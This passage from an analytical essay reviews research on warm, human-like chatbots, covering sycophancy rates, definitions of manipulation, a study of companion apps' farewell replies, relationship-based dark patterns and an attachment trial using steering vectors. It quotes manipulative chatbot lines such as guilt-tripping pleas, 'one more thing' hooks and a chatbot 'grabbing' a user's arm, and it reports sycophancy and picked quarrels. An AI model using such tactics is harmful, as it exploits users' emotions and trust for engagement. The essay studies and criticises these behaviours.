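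Current models still agree too readily. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer. Depending on the model, an automated judge found sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the conversations. These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because the team wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured those on which one of the tested models had already failed. The experiment didn't vary how human the models seemed, so it can't show that warmth caused the failures.

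It does show that a developer can reduce sycophancy without making a chatbot cold. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was instructed to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failure rate fell from 64% to 7%, but its failure rate in scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 42%. A different instruction, which asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 25% with almost no failures of acknowledgement. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may do less well elsewhere.

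### Why standard tests missed the errors

A company that made its model warmer could easily have concluded from common tests that nothing had gone wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues ran three such tests on their models: multiple-choice questions across many subjects, school mathematics problems, and harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. The warm models scored about the same as the originals, except that the small Llama did worse on the multiple-choice questions.

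These tests put little social pressure on a model. Multiple-choice questions leave no room to soften an answer, and the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't affect anyone's feelings. The extra errors appeared when the models answered in their own words, often on subjects where many people believe something false. They became more common when the user was sad or had already stated a wrong answer, which is rarely the case in exam questions.

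Better-chosen tests would have caught some of the damage. The warm models did worse on four sets of questions that developers also commonly use, even when the questions were asked plainly. But a developer who used only the plain versions would have measured a gap of about 7 points and missed the 12-point gap that appeared when the user was emotional and had a false belief. Tests can also be too short. In Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them.

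### Counting the errors that users accept

A wrong answer usually does harm only if somebody accepts it. A simple formula brings together the system's reliability and the user's trust:

accepted errors per 1,000 answers = 1,000 × error rate × share of errors accepted

Suppose a company gives its health chatbot a warmer persona. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
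| Error rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of errors accepted | 50% | 60% |
| **Accepted errors per 1,000 answers** | **50** | **90** |
| Share of correct answers rejected | 20% | 12% |
| **Correct answers rejected per 1,000 answers** | **180** | **102** |

Together, the two changes nearly double the number of accepted errors, from 50 to 90, though neither looks dramatic. The higher error rate alone would have raised the number to 75, and users' greater readiness to agree alone would have raised it to 60. The combined increase of 40 is more than the separate increases of 25 and 10 added together, because users also become readier to accept the additional errors.

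Some users can fare worse than the average. Suppose the error rate for people who mention that they are sad rose by 12 points, close to the gap that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, instead of 5. With the other figures unchanged, those users would accept 132 errors per 1,000 answers. They may also be the least inclined to argue with a chatbot that responds kindly, which would raise the share of errors they accept.

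Published results should not go straight into the formula. Ibrahim and colleagues measured changes in error rates, and Yazan and colleagues measured agreement with wrong answers, but they used different chatbots and questions. The formula is more useful for showing what a company would have to measure. Testing the model alone gives the error rate, but finding the share of errors that people accept requires watching them use the product on questions whose answers the company already knows.

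The last two rows of the table show why reducing trust isn't always an improvement. Before the chatbot was given a warmer persona, users rejected 180 correct answers and accepted 50 wrong ones, making 230 bad decisions. Afterwards they made 192, even though the chatbot had become less accurate. That would be an improvement in a pub quiz. But when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child, accepting a wrong answer could put the child in hospital, while rejecting a correct one may only mean a phone call to a pharmacist.

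## When influence becomes manipulation

Critics of human-like design worry about chatbots steering people, as well as giving them wrong information such as an incorrect dose of paracetamol. A system that steers people gets them to stay, spend money or change their minds, much as a needy friend or a charming salesman would. Much influence is harmless and some is welcome, so the critics need a way to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

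Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but they largely agree that it differs from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion means leaving them only one sensible option, as a mugger does. Many tactics fit neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. He could exaggerate the advantages of his own idea, which works only if she doesn't notice the exaggeration, or threaten to sulk, which works only if she notices the threat. He could also nag her or make her doubt her judgement.

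### Three definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally affects another person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Manipulators can lie, but they can also influence a person's desires and emotions. Hiding the influence matters because people can usually allow for an influence they know about. For example, a diner who knows that the waiter earns commission on the wine can discount the recommendation.

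The obvious difficulty is open pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who openly guilt-trips another person has usually tried to hide the tactic and failed, so this is attempted manipulation. That may be right about a clumsy guilt trip, but it doesn't fit the teenager, who wants the parent to notice the nagging every time.

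Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, tries to cover both hidden and open tactics. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or emotion, such as guilt out of proportion to what they did. Noggle argues that pressure is manipulative only when it gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys a nagging child a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. Either way, the manipulator is trying to get someone to make a mistake. But a tired parent may correctly conclude that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone, and may still feel manipulated despite having made no mistake.

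In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) looks instead at how the influencer chose the method. Ideally, influencers show people the reasons they have for doing or believing something. Manipulators pick whatever works and don't care whether it reveals any reasons. On this account, even good arguments can be manipulative. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives voters rational arguments only because she expects this to win her the election.

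The indifference account may be too broad. A songwriter who picks a sad melody because sad songs sell isn't revealing reasons to anybody, yet few people would call the song manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that too many generative AI systems might count as manipulative under the definition and treats this as an open problem.

### When nobody chose the words

People who sulk generally have some idea what they want to achieve by it, but a language model that generates "please don't go" may have no aim, and nobody at the company that runs it may have read the line. Suppose a company chooses its companion's persona by A/B testing for return visits, as described earlier, and the winning version pleads with people when they try to leave. The company wanted users to come back, but nobody there decided to make them feel guilty.

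Under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intent, this company doesn't seem to be manipulating users until an employee reads the transcripts, works out why this version is winning and keeps it anyway. From then on, the company is knowingly exploiting a weakness, and users can't see the test that produced the persona. Awkwardly, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by not reading its transcripts.

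Noggle's 2020 definition has a similar gap, because it describes manipulation as an attempt to cause a mistake, and the company was only trying to keep its customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Noggle's 2025 version as covering influence that works by inducing a mistake. On that reading, the plea was manipulative if it gave the user a false belief or kept them up when they thought they should be asleep, regardless of who wrote it.

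Klenk's account fits this case best because it replaces intention with function, the effect that explains why a feature is there. A web page that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, even if no designer meant to trap anyone. Similarly, the company kept the pleading persona because it brought users back, regardless of whether they had a good reason to stay.

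That doesn't settle whom to blame. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks people can manipulate others recklessly, by wanting a result without caring how they get it. A company that selects for return visits without ever checking what produces them fits this description well. Chai's experiment, described earlier, worked the same way, since its reward model chose replies by predicting whether users would keep writing, but that alone doesn't show what the chosen replies were like.

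### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) quotes him explaining that a goodbye is useful to study because the user clearly wants to go. In the team's preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye to the chatbot.

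The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. The researchers opened new accounts or conversations, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and sent a prewritten goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app. The paper refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the users were simulated. Two people checked each reply for manipulation.

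They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's, 13.5% of Chai's and none of Flourish's.

An August 2025 version of the paper gave an overall figure of 43%, while later reports give 37.4%. The counts for each app support the lower figure, since the five apps that used these tactics did so in 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish would lower the share to 31%. The HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the latest summary, gives the figure as "over one-third".

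The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and later tested five of them in experiments. The table combines the results. The examples are lines the team took from the apps, except the one for ignoring the goodbye, which is invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the reply | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
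| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going", while "grabbing" the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Asking about the user's favourite film as if nobody had said goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
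| Neutral farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" in the chat experiment; "Okay. That's all for now" in the quitting one | – | 0.23 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they don't seem to depend on a long relationship. That also means the audit can't show how often people get such replies after using a companion for a year.

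On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random. Some of these characters may be possessive by design, and a user who chooses a jealous character might be disappointed by a polite farewell. This could explain some of the replies in which a character grabs the user's arm, but it is less plausible for Replika, where the researchers created a new profile for each conversation. Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave, but it is only one wellness app, so we can't tell from it whether a romantic companion could do the same and still make money.

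### Why people stayed

More than 3,300 American adults took part in the team's experiments. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to choose one of three prewritten goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of the five manipulative lines. Participants could then press a prominent button to leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

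All five lines made people stay longer and write more. After the neutral farewell, people stayed in the chat for another 16 seconds on average. Those told that Jessie wanted to say "one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages instead of 0.23. That increase in messages is about 14 times the neutral group's figure and is apparently the source of the widely quoted "14x", though the extra chat lasted only about a minute and a half.

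The experiment may also exaggerate the effect. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and people who needed to leave might have been harder to keep in the conversation. Participants also had to send another message to find out what the "one more thing" was, so that line was almost certain to raise the message count.

Participants then rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity helped explain why the "one more thing" line worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five lines, but not the extra time, which suggests annoyed people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects. This analysis is weaker than the main result because the researchers assigned the farewells at random but only measured the feelings.

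A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment. It compared the "one more thing" line with a neutral farewell after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment stayed at around 57. The line worked equally well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it didn't depend on people having built much of a relationship with the AI.

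The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant replied to a manipulative line at least once. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, 43% were polite and 15% reacted negatively. After Jessie "grabbed" them, one asked, "Are you threatening me?" When Jessie claimed to exist only for another participant, that person replied that Jessie was about to stop existing, and added "lol". But when Jessie asked one participant, "Don't I matter to you at all?", they replied, "You have been more than enough."

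The last experiment tested whether these tactics could drive customers away. In it, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional company's app and said whether they would stop using it. As the table shows, the coercive, needy and pressuring lines made people more inclined to quit, while the premature exit and fear of missing out lines had no significant effect. The most effective line for keeping people in the chat therefore did not seem to drive customers away, at least among people who were imagining that they used the app. A company that looked only at engagement and cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

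### Whether the replies were manipulative

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when it uses fear of missing out, so "one more thing" best fits the hidden-influence account. Readers can see the line but may not notice its effect on them. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, people who perceive a manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Susser and colleagues would predict this, since people can allow for an influence they have noticed.

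The hidden-influence account fits "Please don't leave, I need you!" less well, because hardly anyone could miss the purpose of that line. Participants still sent about four times as many messages after it as after a neutral farewell. Susser and colleagues could call the plea a failed attempt at manipulation that had other effects, and the transcripts partly support them, since someone who stays to joke about the chatbot's death hasn't been taken in.

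On Noggle's account, whether the influence was manipulative depends on the person. The participant who made the joke probably made no mistake, but anyone who believed that Jessie needed them did, as did anyone who stayed out of politeness while thinking they ought to go. A human friend who says "one more thing" usually has something in mind, whereas a language model may generate the phrase before it has determined what the thing is, as in the game of twenty questions described earlier. In that case, anyone who stayed because they thought a particular piece of news was waiting acted on a false belief.

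On Klenk's account, all five lines would be manipulative if companies use them because they keep people in the chat, but the audit can't establish that this is the reason. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training for engagement or something nobody planned. A model trained on many romantic novels might produce a clingy farewell without any commercial pressure.

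Klenk's account is the best of the three for judging a company's design, because an investigator can check which measurements the developer used to select replies and what it did about the results. Noggle's is better for deciding whether a particular user has a complaint, and it does not treat every extra message as a success for the manipulator. The hidden-influence account helps explain why recognising a tactic can weaken it, but it does not count pressure as manipulation when people can see it and still find it hard to resist.

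Some manipulative replies are worse than others. Most philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong but that other considerations can outweigh this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Few people would condemn him, though it would have been better to help her some other way. It might be similarly excusable for an AI companion to guilt-trip a diabetic user into taking their insulin. That excuse doesn't apply when the guilt trip is meant to prolong a chat, though a lost minute is a small harm unless it happens every night.

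The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away people's autonomy, since they still make their own choices. The participants did make their own choices, as they could press the exit button at any time. Massimo Renzo replies, in effect, that this is the problem, because manipulators work against their targets by using the targets' own ability to choose. The participant who reassured Jessie was free to leave and was being kind. A company that chose such a plea because of its results would be using that kindness.

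### Other ways to exploit a relationship

A "dark pattern" is an interface that gets users to act against their own interests, such as a countdown timer that rushes shoppers into a purchase. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe a newer kind that exploits people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They draw on interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's conversations with Character.AI personas.

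They identify seven patterns: chatbots pick arguments, discourage other relationships, simulate intimacy, keep prolonging the conversation, ask for care, flatter users and make them doubt their own thoughts. Several of these also occur when the user isn't saying goodbye. One user explained that arguments with a companion quickly used up the free messages, "and then you have to pay". This is a particularly clear case because the user is paying to repair a quarrel that the chatbot started. Showing that anyone had planned this would still require evidence from inside the company.

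Another user's companion would write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. Sometimes she comforted it, and sometimes she generated a different reply but then felt bad for erasing what it "said". On Noggle's account, she may have been manipulated into feeling guilt that didn't fit the situation. She also disliked how often the line appeared, so the influence wasn't hidden from her.

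In a stranger case, a user asked Claude for an essay, and it added an acknowledgements section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession, and a romantic relationship with the chatbot followed. The line had no obvious purpose. If it was an accident of training, it changed her life considerably but did not manipulate her under any of the three definitions, since even Klenk requires an influence to have a function.

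Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praised a question, answered it and then offered to do more, such as suggesting further ways to cook potatoes. These offers can be useful. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system uses with the one it would use if the aim were to show people their reasons for acting. An assistant designed with that aim would offer a shopping list to someone planning dinner, but it would sometimes stop after answering. If an assistant makes an offer after every answer, even when there is nothing useful left to do, the offers probably serve another purpose.

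Hiniker and colleagues' paper shows that these patterns exist but not how common they are. The people in romantic relationships chose which excerpts to share, and the Character.AI conversations were conducted to look for problems. Some of the business motives are also speculative. The team says it is "easy to imagine" a company charging for a companion that shares its secrets, but that is not evidence that any company does this.

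### Arguments and apparent friendship

The farewell experiments don't quite show that seeming human makes a system more persuasive. They varied Jessie's last line but not how human Jessie seemed, and people in the neutral group had been chatting with the same friendly persona. Withholding information also keeps people watching a television series, which they don't think of as a friend.

The replies offer some indirect evidence. Among the participants who kept writing, about 55% were polite after the premature-exit and neglect lines, but only 22% were polite after "one more thing", the line that worked best. Politeness makes more sense towards somebody who might have feelings, so apparent humanity may have contributed more to the effect of the needy lines. Even with those lines, looking human may matter less than seeming to need something. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing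 a digital baby alien that died if its owner neglected it. Many owners became deeply attached to it even though they knew it wasn't sentient.

AI systems can be very good at changing people's opinions, which is a different task from delaying their exit. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results compare AI with people, so they don't show how much of the AI's success came from its arguments and how much from its manner. Merely seeming human is unlikely to explain its advantage, since the debate champions and canvassers were human too.

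Fundraising also shows how much the three definitions can differ. Suppose a chatbot openly asks for money and gives true, relevant facts about a good charity. It hides nothing, and the donors make no mistake. But if the developer trained the system only to maximise donations, and it gives true facts because those happen to work, Klenk's account implies that it is manipulating the donors. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the account. In the account's defence, the same system would switch to false or misleading claims if those raised more money, and donors couldn't tell this from one honest conversation.

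Covert persuasion isn't necessarily more effective than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

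The open chatbot had more opportunity to argue because its conversation was about the policy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and most people don't mention economic policy when they want help with an email. Still, the result counts against the idea that weeks of friendly contact let a chatbot quietly change what people think. The covert chatbot was manipulative by the hidden-influence definition, even though it had almost no effect. A company could therefore wrong its users this way without affecting them much, although a one-point shift across millions of people could matter in a close vote.

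To isolate the effect of seeming human, researchers have to change only the presentation, not the content. Yazan and colleagues' experiment on trust, described earlier, came close to this, and people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. But Reani and colleagues found that an investment adviser's human-like presentation had no significant direct effect on trust. A system's manner can probably make it somewhat more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed and concerns quiz answers and pretend investments more than political or moral views.

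A better test would vary the quality of the arguments as well as the friendliness of the chatbot. Some people would get strong arguments for a policy and others weak ones, from either a plain system or a companion they had used for several weeks. If friendliness only made people read more carefully, it should make the strong arguments more persuasive but not the weak ones. If people accepted weak arguments from the companion that they rejected from the plain system, they would be making a mistake in Noggle's sense. A company that knew this, hid it from users and kept using the companion to persuade them would meet all three definitions of manipulation.

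## Attachment and dependence

People who talk to an AI companion every evening for weeks may find it hard to give up, even if it never tries to change their minds. Heavy use, attachment and dependence are different, so it would be wrong to call all of these people addicted. Heavy use means spending a lot of time or sending many messages. Attachment is an emotional bond, which shows when someone turns to the system for comfort or misses it. Dependence is continued use that the user finds hard to stop and that crowds out other things they value.

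Heavy use of a chatbot, attachment to it and dependence on it are different things. A translator who works with a chatbot eight hours a day may feel nothing for it. A widower who spends five minutes each night telling a companion chatbot about his day is attached to it, even though he uses it little. He becomes dependent if he starts cancelling dinners with his daughter to talk to it and can't stop when he tries. Questionnaires don't always distinguish these. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured "emotional dependence" by how distressed people felt when separated from a chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. The widower could score highly on that measure even if he had never cancelled a dinner to talk to the chatbot.

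Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. People mostly want what they like. But someone scrolling through a phone may be bored by everything on it and still not put it down, and people with severe addictions can crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. A company that counts return visits is measuring wanting and can easily mistake it for liking.

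### When attachment to a machine does harm

Attachment is not harmful in itself, even when it is one-sided, as it is with a house. People get attached to dogs, houses and football clubs, and few of them need help. Attachment to a chatbot does harm when it leads users to decisions they would not make if they understood the system, or when it takes time, sleep or money from things they care about more. It also makes users vulnerable to the company, which can exploit the bond, as with the farewell tactics described earlier, or change the product and leave them grieving.

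Some cases would worry almost everyone. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether chatbots reinforce one-sided attachment, simulates users who describe being cut off from other people, become almost totally dependent on the chatbot and treat it as one of their most important relationships. *CoMPASS* argues that a chatbot shouldn't encourage this, whatever is true of companionship in general. That seems right when all three occur together, but a housebound person might reasonably call a chatbot one of their most important relationships and still want more human company.

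It is often hard to tell whether real users are helped or harmed. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews and diaries from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The relationships typically began because something was missing from the person's human relationships, and deepened because the intimacy took little effort and was always available. Participants described comfort, validation and a useful addition to mental health treatment, but also over-attachment and an altered sense of reality. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group that another team called "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness but also score higher on problematic use. Whether these people are worse off depends on what the chatbot has replaced in their lives, which neither score measures.

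People also become attached to AI systems outside companion apps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with a language model, found that attached users most often treated it as a substitute therapist, and that many others treated it as a romantic partner. Most were attached to the AI system itself, not to a character they had created. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes a 2025 survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of the third who had, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

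### A month with five versions of one chatbot

That survey was the start of the most informative experiment so far on whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment. Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted to adjust how strongly a chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship with its user, as a pharmacologist adjusts a dose. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings outsiders can modify.

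A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to push the output in a particular direction. If *h* is the activation at one layer and *v* is the vector, the model carries on with

*h* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. To find *v*, the team assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They searched for a vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more probable when added and the avoiding ones more probable when subtracted. They then set λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At the top of this range the chatbot joked, claimed experiences and feelings, and showed investment in the user. At the bottom it was cold and formal, and at zero it was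 ordinary Llama.

The team could have used instructions such as "be friendly" instead of steering, but a participant can override those during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

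In the main trial, 1,996 of the 2,028 adults chatted with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and a task, with half talking about their emotional lives and half debating British policy. They also gave half of all participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

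The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All the ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Extra points for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
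| Relying on it or its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | 11.0 |
| Whether AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | 4.9 |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked when the AI was moderately friendly (λ = 0.5), and people liked the most effusive version less. A company that makes its AI as intimate as possible may therefore lead fewer people to become attached than one that makes it moderately friendly.

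Liking and wanting diverged during the month. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations as the month went on, even as they felt less and less understood. Their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. In a human friendship the early excitement also fades, but people usually come to feel better understood.

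The rise in sadness is less alarming than it sounds because it came mostly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and occurred with the cold versions too. Some people may have been sorry to lose a pleasant routine that paid £12 an hour, but that can't explain the 6-point difference between versions, because users of every version were losing the same routine.

The team also tested attachment through participants' behavior. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye, with odds about twice as high as in the group that had met the chatbot only once. But the relationship-seeking versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes overall than the relationship-avoiding ones. People said goodbye most often to the moderately friendly version and surprisingly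 often to the coldest, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest felt more negative afterwards.

Kirk and colleagues then looked at each person's trend. Liking and sadness both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. For 14%, liking rose while sadness fell. The remaining 23% liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, a pattern the team calls a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one. The estimate is one in 11 when people who talk about their emotions with a relationship-seeking version are compared with people who debate policy with an avoiding one.

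The researchers sorted people by the direction of each trend, regardless of its size, so the 23% figure is not an estimate of how many users become dependent. Someone whose liking slipped by half a point counts the same as someone who came to resent the chatbot and cry over it. Many people with the cold versions also fell into this group, and people could be included without having tried and failed to stop, or having given up anything for the chatbot. The estimates of one in 23 and one in 11 are more useful because they come from comparing randomly assigned versions.

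The month of conversations had little effect on participants' mental health. The team combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional and one for social health. Relationship-seeking made no difference to either score, with a margin of error of only ±0.05 standard deviations for emotional health. It improved mood slightly more immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved and those who discussed their emotions had not changed, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. The comparison with the single-session group is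 weaker because the researchers recruited that group separately.

The shift in beliefs about consciousness may matter more in the long run. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but a month with a relationship-seeking version moved their answers about AI in general by nearly 5 points, while one session had no detectable effect. The surveys described earlier found little change in the American public's view over five years, so any such effect must so far be small, limited to some users, or cancelled out by growing familiarity.

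Adding the vector also made the model more sycophantic, which weakens the whole comparison. In the team's tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the attachment may therefore be a response to flattery, and a chatbot that was warm but willing to disagree might have had a different effect.

### Why ratings of short chats mislead developers

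Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgements of single replies or short conversations, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions had an 11-point advantage in engagement on the first day, nearly three times what remained after twenty sessions. A short test would miss both the fall in engagement with these versions (0.17 points per session) and the rise in engagement with the relationship-avoiding ones (0.19 points per session).

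However, people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the end of the trial. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this. The two kinds of chatbot scored about the same on helpfulness throughout.

Measuring later helps only if the developer measures the right outcome. After a month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were still sadder to part with them and more interested in AI companionship. A developer who chose between versions by asking users whether they planned to come back would have picked the moderately friendly one, even though its appeal was fading and it had not improved its users' health.

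Kirk and colleagues found that commercial models had become more relationship-seeking. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched Llama steered at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered model to the level at which people became most attached.

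This is good evidence of a trend in those years, although one language model did all the scoring, each model gave only one reply to each prompt, and the prompts came from a set written to bring out differences in relationship-seeking. The scores also can't show why the trend occurred, since either training on short-term approval or a deliberate decision to make assistants more pleasant would produce it.

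### Whether companions reduce loneliness

The best evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), a series of experiments led by Julian De Freitas, who later studied farewells. In one, people spent fifteen minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 after the person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier. The groups were small (54 people with the chatbot and 46 with a person) because about half of those recruited failed a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included most of those who had failed.

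A longer experiment had 314 people chat with a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell by about 6 points on average after each chat. But it also fell over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not widen. The companion seems to have given people the same modest relief each day without making them steadily less lonely. In an article by Schoenberger on the research, the marketing professor Erik Hermann calls this "momentary relief from loneliness".

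The team's next experiment is the strongest evidence in favour of human-like design. They assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The first, "Jessie", was a caring companion, the second was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, but didn't fall with the third chatbot. Since all three used the same model, the difference must come from how the researchers instructed and presented it.

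Feeling heard appears to explain much of this. When participants rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", Jessie averaged 71 out of 100 and the assistant averaged 25. People who felt more heard also became less lonely, and feeling heard accounted for more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed. The researchers didn't randomly assign how heard people felt, so people may have felt heard partly because they were already cheering up.

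The Sparrows' objection to robot companions, described earlier, would apply only to relief that depends on a false belief. A user can also feel heard because the reply addressed what they had said and included a detail they had mentioned before, such as something about their sister.

Chatbots that bring brief relief may not make people less lonely over time. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-semester student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The reduction was around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger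 Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

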